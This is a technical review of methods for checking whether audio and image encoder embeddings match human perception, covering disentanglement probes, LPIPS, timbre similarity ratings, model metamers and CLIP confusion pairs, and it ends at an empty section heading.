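Fréchet distance tracked the drop in classification accuracy most closely as the changes got stronger. But it doesn't follow individual clips, so it would be 0 if the embeddings of a violin and a flute swapped places exactly. It was also misleading for comparing the networks on one of the two datasets, where OpenL3's embeddings shifted more than YAMNet's even though OpenL3 remained more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues recommend combining it with the clustering measure.

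OpenL3's embeddings moved unexpectedly far when a filter removed high frequencies. The model had learned to match sound to video, and heavily compressed videos tend to have both muffled sound and visible flaws in the picture. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that it used this correlation as a shortcut. If so, comparing embedding distances gave the first hint that the model relied on muffled sound, a spurious feature in its training data.

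Unlike the 2019 test, synesis also doesn't use the other clips as a baseline for its invariance scores. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they could still be the two most different items in a collection where every vector starts with 10.

### Music generators that should separate structure from timbre

Some music generators are designed to let a user play the melody of one clip with the sound of another. They split each clip into a structure embedding, which changes over time and should hold the notes and rhythm, and a timbre embedding, which is a single vector that should hold the sound of the instrument. Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, used synesis to check whether this split works. They retrained three such models, SS-VQ-VAE, TS-DSAE and AFTER,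 on the same 145-hour collection of synthetic music.

They replaced the original disentanglement test with one for paired embeddings. For each task, they trained one probe on the embedding that should contain the answer and another on both embeddings joined together. With $z_t$ as the embedding meant for the task and $z_s$ as the other, the leakage is

$$\Delta=\left|\text{Acc}\left(g'(z_t\oplus z_s)\right)-\text{Acc}\left(g(z_t)\right)\right|$$

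If the timbre embedding contains nothing about chords, adding it should not help a probe name them. The table gives each model's score with the intended embedding alone, then $\Delta$. For tempo, the score is an error, so lower is better.

| Task | Intended embedding | SS-VQ-VAE | TS-DSAE | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument (92 classes) | Timbre | 0.982, Δ 0.002 | 0.286, Δ 0.015 | 0.284, Δ 0.068 |
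| Chord type (4 classes) | Structure | 0.462, Δ 0.311 | 0.243, Δ 0.066 | 0.263, Δ 0.001 |
| Root note (12 classes) | Structure | 0.401, Δ 0.318 | 0.354, Δ 0.034 | 0.311, Δ 0.009 |
| Tempo (error) | Structure | 0.496, Δ 0.478 | 0.187, Δ 0.174 | 0.745, Δ 0.382 |

The models did not keep timbre and structure separate. In SS-VQ-VAE, the timbre embedding contained a lot of information about chords and notes. In AFTER, the structure embedding contained information about the instrument. In all three models, adding the timbre embedding greatly improved tempo predictions.

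Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues call TS-DSAE the most balanced model because joining its embeddings had only marginal effects. This holds for instruments and notes, but joining the embeddings cut the tempo error from 0.187 to about 0.013, so most of what a linear probe could learn about tempo depended on the embedding meant to exclude it.

Some of the small values of $\Delta$ are also weak evidence of separation. SS-VQ-VAE's timbre embedding already identified 98.2% of the instruments, so adding the structure embedding could have raised accuracy by at most 0.018, however much information about timbre it contained. AFTER's $\Delta$ of 0.001 on chords is weak evidence because the probe did little better with either embedding than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four chord types.

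The study also reports the trade-off between informativeness and equivariance that appeared in the speech networks. SS-VQ-VAE was the most informative model on most tasks and had the lowest representation equivariance. But its embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, compared with 16 or fewer in the other models. The amount of time-stretching could also be estimated most accurately from its embeddings, with an error of 0.032 compared with about 0.08 for the other two. Because the three models differ in so many ways, the trade-off is only a possibility.

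To find out which training methods help, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues retrained AFTER without some of them. Removing the adversarial loss, which penalises the structure embedding when a second network can predict the timbre from it, raised leakage on the instrument task from 0.068 to 0.151. Removing the pitch and tempo augmentations unexpectedly made the timbre embedding slightly more invariant to pitch, with similarity rising from 0.546 to 0.576. In MULE, by contrast, pitch-shifting had clearly made the embeddings more stable.

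When Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues stretched the recordings to change their tempo, the timbre embeddings kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to 0.996 with the originals, which suggests that they ignore tempo. Yet probes recovered a lot of tempo information from them. Tempo may take up a small part of the vector that a probe can amplify but that barely affects the distance. Or these embeddings may all be very similar to one another, in which case 0.99 would not be especially close. Measuring how similar the stretched clips are to unrelated ones would settle which explanation is right.

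If tempo does take up only a small part of the vector, it would do little harm in a search for similar timbres. It could still matter in a generator, because the decoder that turns embeddings back into sound is a trained network and can use small differences, as a probe can. A user who borrowed the timbre of a fast clip might then get some of its speed too. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues leave listening tests of the generated music to future work.

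## Human similarity judgments as the reference: images and instrument sounds

A distance computed from the input only approximates what people perceive. When an encoder's distances don't match it, as happened with the networks and MFCC distances in the 2019 music test, either one may be wrong. The comparison also favors encoders that share features with the distance formula. Asking people which inputs seem alike avoids both problems, though it is slower and people don't always agree.

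Pixel distances can disagree with perceived similarity. Suppose a grey image patch has one-pixel-wide stripes that alternate in brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. Blurring can set every pixel to 0.5, which removes the stripes but changes each pixel by only 0.1. Brightening the patch by 0.15 keeps the stripes, yet the blurred copy is closer to the original in Euclidean distance. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 0.2, although most viewers would see the same pattern.

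The main obstacle to using human judgments is the number of comparisons. Rating every pair among $n$ items takes $n(n-1)/2$ ratings, which is 91 for 14 items but 499,500 for the 1,000 excerpts in the 2019 test, not counting pairs that include altered versions of the excerpts.

People can also mean different things by "similar". Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, which depends on whether the viewer cares more about colour or shape. They add that human judgments may not form a distance. For instance, someone might find A more like B than B is like A, whereas a distance is the same in both directions.

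### Choosing the closer of two distorted images

Zhang and colleagues made the question easier by asking for a choice instead of a rating. A person sees an original image patch and two distorted versions, and picks the version closer to the original. An encoder matches that choice if the chosen version has the smaller embedding distance to the original. The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, which keeps people's attention on details such as colour and texture instead of objects.

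This is a finer test than the within-space test, which only checks whether a changed clip is closer to its original than to unrelated clips. But the finer test never compares different originals, so an encoder could do well on it and still arrange unrelated images badly.

The distortions came from several sources:

- 20 basic operations, including noise, blur, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression
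- 308 combinations of two such operations
- 96 small networks, trained briefly to repair or recolour images so that they would leave typical flaws
- real programs for enlarging images, colouring them, sharpening video and inserting extra video frames

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 choices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each choice took about three seconds. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers mixed in pairs with an obvious answer, and about 90% of workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

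The networks are convolutional, so each layer produces a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. Let $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ be the original's vector at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}$ the distorted version's. The distance is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\|^2$$

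where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ holds a weight for each channel, meaning each entry of the vectors. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the vectors at one position are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and both weights are 1, that position contributes 0.4, which is twice the cosine distance. With weights of 1 and 0, it contributes only 0.04, because the distance ignores the second channel.

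Zhang and colleagues first set every weight to 1, which tests the network's distances as they are. They then learned the weights from people's choices and called the result LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

Five people judged each test item. A method earns the share of them who made the same choice, so guessing scores 50%.

| Distance | Artificial distortions (%) | Real programs (%) | All six test sets (%) |
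|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM, a hand-designed formula | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| VGG, an image classifier | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| BiGAN, trained without labels | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| AlexNet, an image classifier | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet with learned weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet trained only on people's choices | 80.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
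| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

In 2018, it was surprising that distances in AlexNet, a network trained to name objects, predicted people's choices better than formulas designed for comparing images. The architecture alone can't explain this, since an untrained network barely beat pixel distance. Labels weren't necessary, since BiGAN, which was trained without them, did about as well as the classifiers.

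When Zhang and colleagues learned the channel weights for AlexNet, about half of the 1,152 weights became zero. An unweighted distance therefore includes many channels that don't help predict people's similarity judgments.

Training on people's choices helped mainly with the kinds of distortion they had judged. Retraining all of AlexNet on the artificial distortions raised its score on new examples of those distortions from 76.8% to 80.6%, but its score on the output of real programs fell slightly, from 65.0% to 64.3%.

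### How well people agree with each other

A program can score higher than the 73.9% that people score if it always predicts the majority choice. For example, if four of five judges choose the left patch, a program that chooses it scores 80%, while a person who would choose it four times out of five scores $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ on average.

The 73.9% figure also appears too high. Zhang and colleagues give the formula $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of people who chose one of the patches. If $p$ is the share among the five judges, the formula counts each judgment as agreeing with itself, which accounts for a fifth of the comparisons. Removing these gives $(73.9-20)/0.8$, or about 67%, for the agreement between two different people. AlexNet's 68.9% is slightly higher, so on these patches its distances may predict a viewer's choice about as well as another viewer's choice does.

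Zhang and colleagues worried that people could choose which aspect of similarity to judge, so they ran a second test with a correct answer. People saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928.

People make errors even on this test. Of every 40 control pairs, 32 were identical and 8 differed by heavy noise. People answered "same" for 70.4% of the controls, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different.

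### More accurate classifiers with less human-like distances

Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks with better features for recognising objects also have distances closer to human judgment. Across networks similar to AlexNet, a network's score for matching people's choices had a correlation of 0.64 with its accuracy at classifying objects. If this continued to hold, anyone who wanted distances that better match human judgment could use the latest classifier.

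*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) found that they do not. Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and scored them on the same choices using the unweighted distance. The networks included ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers, all much more accurate than AlexNet in their standard forms. The researchers varied the width, depth, training time and several other settings.

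In their standard forms, all of these networks scored below AlexNet's 68.9% on matching people's choices, and those that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of the images correctly and scored 68.5% on matching people's choices, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2%.

Shrinking the networks further helped until ResNet-6, which scored 69.1%. Versions with fewer than six layers did worse at both classification and predicting people's choices. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-6, the correlation between accuracy and the score on people's choices was −0.84, so the overall relationship is an upside-down U. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 predicted people's choices about equally well, although their accuracies differed by 45 percentage points.

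Kumar and colleagues describe the upper edge of their results as a Pareto frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network in the study beats it on accuracy or agreement with people's choices without doing worse on the other. Networks with accuracies of about 20% to 40% agreed best with people's choices. Above this range, the best agreement falls as accuracy rises.

Training time had the clearest effect. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 matched human similarity judgments most closely within the first few passes through the data, and agreement then fell as accuracy rose. Both changes happened in steps that followed the training schedule. The table shows how much each network's agreement with human judgments improved under the best single change that reduced its accuracy, such as stopping early or making it narrower.

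| Network | Standard settings (%) | Best after one change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| Vision transformer B/8 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| Vision transformer L/4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

Another setting, weight decay, pulls a network's weights towards zero. For most of the networks, the usual value gave the best accuracy but the worst agreement with people, and both higher and lower values improved agreement. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced both accuracy and agreement, so making a network less accurate doesn't always improve its agreement with people.

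The differences are small in absolute terms. EfficientNet-B5 and ResNet-6 are 1.9 points apart, so one correctly predicts about two more judgments per hundred than the other. But training raised AlexNet only 4.6 points above an untrained network, so a 1.9-point difference is fairly large by comparison.

### Explanations that Kumar and colleagues tested

None of the explanations that they tried accounts for the trade-off.

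| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The distance wrongly compares images position by position | Use distances that summarise the whole image | Scores rose, but accurate networks still did worse |
| Accurate networks ignore distortions | Compare their distances to the closer and farther patch | No positive link between this sensitivity and agreement |
| The best features are in only a few layers | Score each layer separately | Deeper networks did worse even at their best layer |
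| Learning many similar classes spoils general features | Train on 50 to 900 classes | Fewer classes narrowed the gap but didn't close it |
| Skip connections spoil the features | Remove them | Shallow and briefly trained networks still did best |
| Accurate networks rely on finer detail | Filter out fine detail and measure accuracy | ResNet-6 relied on it more than ResNet-200 |

Kumar and colleagues tested sensitivity with an average that doesn't show how often the network is wrong. They took items on which all the judges agreed and averaged how much further away the network placed the rejected patch than the chosen one. If this difference is 0.2 on each of two items, the network gets both right. If the differences are 0.5 and −0.1, the average is still 0.2, but the network gets the second item wrong. The average for ResNet-200 stayed constant during training, but the network could still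 have been making more mistakes.

Learning channel weights from people's choices narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8. This suggests that about half of the gap comes from how a plain distance weights the channels rather than from information that ResNet-200 has lost.

The whole-image distances are useful even though they don't explain the trade-off. One averages each channel over all positions before comparing two images, so a small shift or warp affects the result less. With this distance, a briefly trained ResNet-6 scored 70.2%, the same as the best network that Zhang and colleagues had trained directly on people's choices.

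All 722 networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The trade-off also appeared in networks trained on larger images, though their scores were lower overall. Many current encoders learn from captions or unlabeled images. The study didn't cover these, so the same trade-off may not apply to them. The trade-off concerns low-level distortions, and a more accurate classifier may still be better at judging which objects are alike.

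Other work examines how much these distances depend on classification. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a perceptual distance needs features from a large pretrained network and proposes an index based on linear prediction instead. The paper also describes an earlier metric, PIM, that was trained without human labels but is competitive with LPIPS on the choices from Zhang and colleagues.

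### A proposed geometric blind spot

An argument in the preprint *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) might help to explain the trade-off. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and doesn't penalise a network for how far its embeddings move when the input changes. If an irrelevant property helped to predict the training labels, the embeddings will continue to respond to it. The preprint has no data on human judgments, so the connection to Kumar and colleagues' results is speculative.

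Rajput proves a version of this claim for a simple model. In one dimension, the input consists of a signal $s$ and a nuisance $n$, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the label is

$$y=s+\rho n+\varepsilon$$

where $\rho>0$ and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. An encoder turns the input into an embedding, and a decoder turns the embedding into a prediction. The decoder's output can change by at most $L$ times the distance that the embedding moves. The argument has three steps:

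1. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is $s+\rho n$. Ignoring $n$ would add $\rho^2$ to the error, so a perfectly trained network has to use it.
2. The prediction therefore changes by $\rho$ for each unit of $n$. The decoder can magnify a movement by at most $L$, so the embedding must move by at least $\rho/L$.
3. If someone adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, the average squared movement of the embedding, $D$, satisfies, to a linear approximation,

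$$D\ge\frac{\sigma^2\rho^2}{L^2}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, $L=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, for example, the average squared movement is at least 0.000625.

The proof shows less than the title suggests. The same steps apply to the signal, so the result only shows that an embedding has to respond to whatever the network uses. It also doesn't determine which inputs are neighbours. Dividing every embedding by 10 and making the decoder ten times as sensitive would reduce the bound by a factor of 100 without changing the order of the distances.

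The theorem also applies only when the nuisance adds information about the label that the signal lacks. In the earlier example, where every violin was recorded on the phone and every flute in the studio, the instrument alone determines the label, so hiss adds nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though a network could well learn to use hiss. Rajput states this restriction and also says that the proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

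The evidence for deep networks is experimental. In the main experiment, Rajput used several methods to train small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, the table shows how strongly the embedding responds to tiny changes in the input. It also shows the average distance between images of the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres. A lower ratio means tighter classes.

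| Training method | Response to tiny changes | Spread within classes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 34.58 | 1.093 |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 1.353 |
| Noisy copies added | 13.09 | 1.074 |
| Noisy copies and a penalty for movement | 8.08 | 0.904 |

Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause as much error as possible, made the embeddings least sensitive to tiny changes but grouped each class least tightly. Reducing this sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself make distances better. The adversarial figures are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

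The penalty has the same form as one that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2019 but didn't test. Rajput scales the embeddings to a fixed length first, so a network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking them. Comparing the last two rows suggests that the penalty tightened the classes beyond what noisy copies alone achieved. In another experiment, on chest X-rays, accuracy under the worst of the tested changes was 82.5% with and without the penalty.

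The argument could explain Kumar and colleagues' results if longer training makes a network use more cues that help with the labels but that people barely notice, and if these cues distort its distances. This is plausible, but a network can have tight classes without its distances matching people's judgments. If an encoder gave every cat the same vector, its classes would be perfectly tight, but its distances couldn't show which of two distorted cats looks closer to the original. Scoring Rajput's networks on people's choices would be a more direct test.

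### Ratings of instrument sounds

Human similarity judgments are much scarcer for sounds than for images. Since the 1970s, psychologists have played listeners pairs of single notes and asked how different they sound. The researchers usually match the notes for pitch, loudness and length so that listeners can concentrate on timbre. They then use the ratings to draw a map, called a timbre space, in which notes that sound alike lie close together. Researchers can't add a new sound to the map without collecting new ratings, which is one reason to look for an encoder that could place it without them.

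Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, combined 21 datasets from 11 studies of timbre similarity published between 1977 and 2020. The combined data has 334 sounds and 2,614 ratings, each averaged over 6 to 40 listeners. This is too little data to train a deep network, so they used the ratings only to test existing encoders and a small new encoder.

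They compared 18 representations:

- three fixed formulas, including MFCCs and spectrograms at several resolutions
- ten embeddings from pretrained networks, including three versions of CLAP, two of CDPAM and several networks for compressing audio
- two "style" embeddings from one of the CLAP networks
- three embeddings from a new network that listens to a synthesiser and predicts its settings, two of them style embeddings

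CDPAM learned from human judgments of audio quality, so it might seem the obvious candidate to match listeners.

Style embeddings come from research on repainting one image in the style of another. There are two versions, and both ignore when a feature occurs. One keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each network feature over all positions. If a feature has the values 1, 5, 3, 3 over time in one sound and 3, 3, 1, 5 in another, its mean and standard deviation are the same in both, although comparing the sounds moment by moment would show a difference. The other version records which features tend to be active together.

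### Absolute values and rankings

Tian and colleagues compared embedding distances with the ratings using two kinds of measure. To compare absolute values, they rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset and calculated the average difference. To compare rankings, they took each sound in turn as a reference and checked whether the embedding put the other sounds in the same order of similarity as listeners did.

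Triplet agreement is the easiest ranking measure to interpret. It resembles the image test because it is based on which of two sounds is closer to a reference. Tian and colleagues left out triplets in which the two ratings differed by 0.1 or less, reasoning that listeners might not notice such a small difference. For example, a triplet counts if listeners rated the two sounds at 0.30 and 0.70 from the reference, but not if they rated them at 0.30 and 0.36.

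An encoder can do well on rankings and badly on absolute values. Suppose listeners place four sounds at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 from a reference, and the embedding distances are the squares of these values, 0, 0.06, 0.25 and 1. The two orders match exactly, but the distances differ by about 0.11 on average. Tian and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with the joint time-frequency scattering transform, one of the fixed formulas, which did moderately well on rankings and poorly on absolute values. This wouldn't matter for nearest-neighbour search, but it could matter when using the distance to train a sound generator.

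### Which representations agreed with listeners

CLAP's style embedding based on means and standard deviations matched the ratings best. In both networks, style embeddings did clearly better than the ordinary embedding. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' finding that averaging over positions improves agreement with people on images. In both studies, the network already contained information that its usual distance captured poorly.

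MFCCs remained competitive and beat many of the trained networks. This gives some independent support to the 2019 test, which used MFCCs to compute its reference distances. But the sounds here were single notes, mostly matched in pitch and loudness, so the result doesn't show that MFCC distances match how similar listeners find two-second excerpts of whole songs, where melody, harmony and rhythm also differ.

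CDPAM did poorly. It was trained on judgments of low-level distortions in speech, which are very different from the contrast between a clarinet and a trumpet. Tian and colleagues think the cause could be either the change from speech to music or the change in the type of difference.

The network that predicts synthesiser settings behaved somewhat like the image classifiers. Its ordinary embedding agreed less well with listeners as training went on, which Tian and colleagues attribute to overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). The style embeddings kept their high agreement. For the final comparison, Tian and colleagues considered only versions from the first of the 100 passes through the training data.

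Tian and colleagues call the best embedding "markedly superior", but reviewers described the gains as modest or marginal in the published conference reviews. The reviewers also asked for results on each dataset. Without these, it's hard to know whether the CLAP style embedding was better on most of the 21 datasets or much better on a few.

One reviewer pointed out that padding could affect the comparison. The version of CLAP used for the style embeddings takes seven seconds of sound, so Tian and colleagues filled the rest with silence. A quarter-second note takes up less than 4% of the input. In datasets where the notes differ in length, the amount of silence could reveal which instrument is playing. Listeners could hear differences in length too, so an encoder isn't necessarily wrong to use them, but the comparison could then overstate how well it captures timbre. Cutting all the notes in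 a dataset to the same length and collecting new ratings would remove this uncertainty.

### Small samples and disagreement among listeners

The 2,614 ratings aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ratings would. In a dataset of 14 sounds, each sound appears in 13 of the 91 pairs, so an encoder that misplaces a single sound can get 13 distances wrong. Some sounds also appear in several datasets. For example, Greek and English listeners rated the same 24 sounds, and these two datasets supply 552 of the 2,614 ratings, about a fifth. A small difference in average score between two encoders could therefore depend on a few unusual sounds.

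Averaging over listeners reduces noise, but much less in the smallest studies. Suppose individual ratings of a pair typically vary by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If six people rate each pair, the difference between two average ratings has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the 0.1 margin for triplets. With 40 people, the standard error is about 0.04. Some triplets in the smallest datasets may therefore have the wrong answer.

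The average rating also may not match any individual listener's judgments. If half the listeners judge notes mainly by brightness and the other half by how sharply the notes begin, the average combines both, and an encoder could match one group perfectly but score badly. In the image data, five judgments per item are enough to compare methods over thousands of items, but a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of which patch most people would choose.

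An encoder's score is easier to judge if we know how well listeners predict one another. We can estimate this from the agreement between the Greek and English ratings, since an encoder is unlikely to match either group much better than the groups match each other. If CLAP's style embedding matched each group about that well, these ratings would leave little room to show further improvement.

The experimental conditions limit what the judgments can be used for. The listeners were mostly musicians or people with some musical background, and the instruments were mainly Western. The instrument studies kept pitch and loudness as constant as possible, so the ratings can't show how an embedding should respond when a violin plays a semitone higher. For the images, people viewed tiny patches on their own screens, with varying brightness and viewing distance. These conditions are realistic for pictures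 on the web but unsuitable for measuring exactly when a distortion becomes visible.

Judgments of one kind of difference may also be a poor guide to another. CDPAM did poorly on timbre, for example, and retraining AlexNet on artificial distortions led to a milder version of the same problem. Other collections of human judgments cover different levels of similarity. Tian and colleagues mention NIGHTS, with 20,000 judgments of images that differ in properties such as pose and shape, and THINGS, with 4.7 million judgments about objects. These would be more useful for choosing a photo-search encoder than choices between a blurred patch and a noisy one.

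## Inputs that people tell apart and a network does not

The 2019 music test and the test based on choices between distorted image patches both change an input and measure how far its embedding moves. An encoder can also fail by giving almost the same embedding to two inputs that look or sound completely different to people. A search program would then return one as a close match for the other.

Small changes can't reveal this failure. Suppose an input consists of two numbers and the encoder keeps only the first, so $E(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Changing either number of the input (1, 0) by 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.1, so the encoder appears to work well. But (1, 50) has the same embedding as (1, 0), and a tester would discover this only by making a large change to the second number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of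 them a network discards. The within-space test compares each changed clip with other originals, but these are ordinary recordings and may not include any that the encoder fails to distinguish.

Researchers have looked for such inputs in two ways. Some compute an input that matches a given embedding, and others search a large collection for pairs that the encoder places close together.

### Matching a photograph from noise

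In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations (the numbers a network computes) at one stage of the network as a natural image or sound. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

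1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and record its activations $A$ at one stage.
2. Start a new input as white noise and compute its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the new input in 24,000 small steps, without changing the network, to reduce the mismatch

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

For example, if $A$ is (3, 4) and $A'$ is (3, 3), the mismatch is 0.2. The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. The network had to give it the same label as the original, and its activations had to match the original's more closely than activations matched within a million random pairs of training examples. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1,000 of those pairs should show the same kind of object, so a metamer was probably closer to its original than another photograph of the same kind would usually be.

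Each stage receives only the output of the stage before it, so two inputs that match at one stage also match at all later ones. A network that recognises dogs has to ignore pose and lighting, so many different pictures should produce similar activations. Such metamers are a fault only if people no longer see a dog in them.

Feather and colleagues showed people 400 photographs or their metamers for 0.3 seconds each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. In an earlier laboratory version, people categorised 88.8% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did about as well or better. Metamers from the early stages of most networks were also fully recognisable, because they looked much like the originals. Recognition fell at later stages, and by the last stages it was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. This happened with all ten standard image classifiers, including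 five trained on larger datasets. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them had no reliable pattern.

The same thing happened with two networks trained to recognise speech. Listeners had to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 793 words. They got 86.3% of natural clips right in the laboratory, but recognition dropped sharply for metamers from the networks' late stages. Many of these metamers sounded like noise.

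### Which changes in training help

Four networks trained without labels, including the contrastive network SimCLR, gave similar results, so labels are not the cause. A classifier gets no penalty for calling noise a dog if noise never appears in training, and SimCLR only has to separate the photographs it receives. Both objectives therefore allowed the networks to drop information that separates a photograph from noise.

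Feather and colleagues tried several changes to the networks and their training:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Better at middle stages for some networks, near chance at the last |
| Training on photographs repainted in other styles | No improvement |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better, but late metamers still harder to recognise than photographs |
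| Random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones | No comparable benefit |
| Blurring the network's grids before shrinking them | Much better at middle stages, little change at the last |

Adversarial training also helped the speech networks. It helped more when it changed the cochleagram, a picture of the sound based on how the ear splits it into frequencies, than when it changed the waveform.

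A network's resistance to small changes is easier to measure than whether people recognise its metamers, but it is a poor guide to which different inputs the network confuses. Across 26 image networks, resistance and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks did better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes about equally well, and people recognised the metamers of one far more often.

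Other networks usually failed to recognise the late metamers of standard networks too, and they did best on those that people recognised. This suggests that each network ignores many differences that other networks detect, and that it doesn't need to ignore them to do the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but inputs that matched several networks at once could look natural.

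### How much depends on the search

A network has many metamers for each photograph, and the search finds only some of them. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that changing the search's loss function can lead to very different conclusions about how well a network matches people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients. When this search generated images from the late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised them far more often than metamers, even though the images were further from the original photographs.

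Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to their search. This made AlexNet's metamers more recognisable, but not as much as adversarial training did. They object to such preferences in principle, because a search that favours natural-looking images can hide the fact that noise also produces the same response in the network.

One unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that the network and people differ. But the recognition rates don't measure what share of a network's metamers are unrecognisable, since the search may not sample them evenly. Small differences in these rates between networks could come from the search. Passing the test also proves little, because an encoder that copied its input would pass perfectly.

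### Photographs that CLIP places together

Metamers do not occur in people's photo libraries, so evidence about an encoder used only to search ordinary photographs has to come from natural inputs. Metamers are more relevant if a program uses the network to generate or clean up images or sound, because the program may drift towards inputs that match well but mean nothing to people.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for such evidence in the encoder CLIP. Its training is contrastive, like the music training described earlier, but each pair is an image and its caption. If two photographs could both have the caption "a dog on the grass", this objective does little to separate their embeddings, even if the dogs face in opposite directions.

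The researchers took photographs from two large collections and selected pairs using two encoders:

- the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings was above 0.95
- the cosine similarity of their embeddings from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was below 0.6

The method extends one from *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023), which searched for pairs of captions that CLIP's text encoder wrongly places close together. It found about 2.1 million such pairs among 616,767 captions. That is only about one in 90,000 possible pairs, but each caption is in about seven of them on average. Rare confusions can therefore still affect search, which looks for the closest items in the whole collection.

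Tong and colleagues chose 150 pairs from the selected photographs and wrote 300 questions about visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing. They used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine kinds, then tested various versions of CLIP on 15 pairs of each kind. A version got credit for a pair only if it matched both images to the right descriptions. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. The table compares an original CLIP network with DFN, a larger version that had the best average score.

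| Kind of difference | Original CLIP (%) | DFN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| State, such as whether the ground is wet | 20.0 | 73.3 |
| Number of objects | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Position relative to other things | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Physical structure | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Text in the image | 6.7 | 13.3 |
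| Viewpoint of the camera | 13.3 | 53.3 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more data help only with state and colour. But DFN's score on viewpoint also rose a lot, from 2 pairs to 8. With only 15 pairs of each kind, single scores are unreliable. For example, the original network scored 53.3% on colour, but a version of it that takes larger images scored 20.0%.

The selection also makes the original CLIP look worse than its successors. *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the pairs were chosen adversarially against the original network. Part of DFN's lead may therefore exist only because it confuses different pairs.

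### Errors in language models built on CLIP

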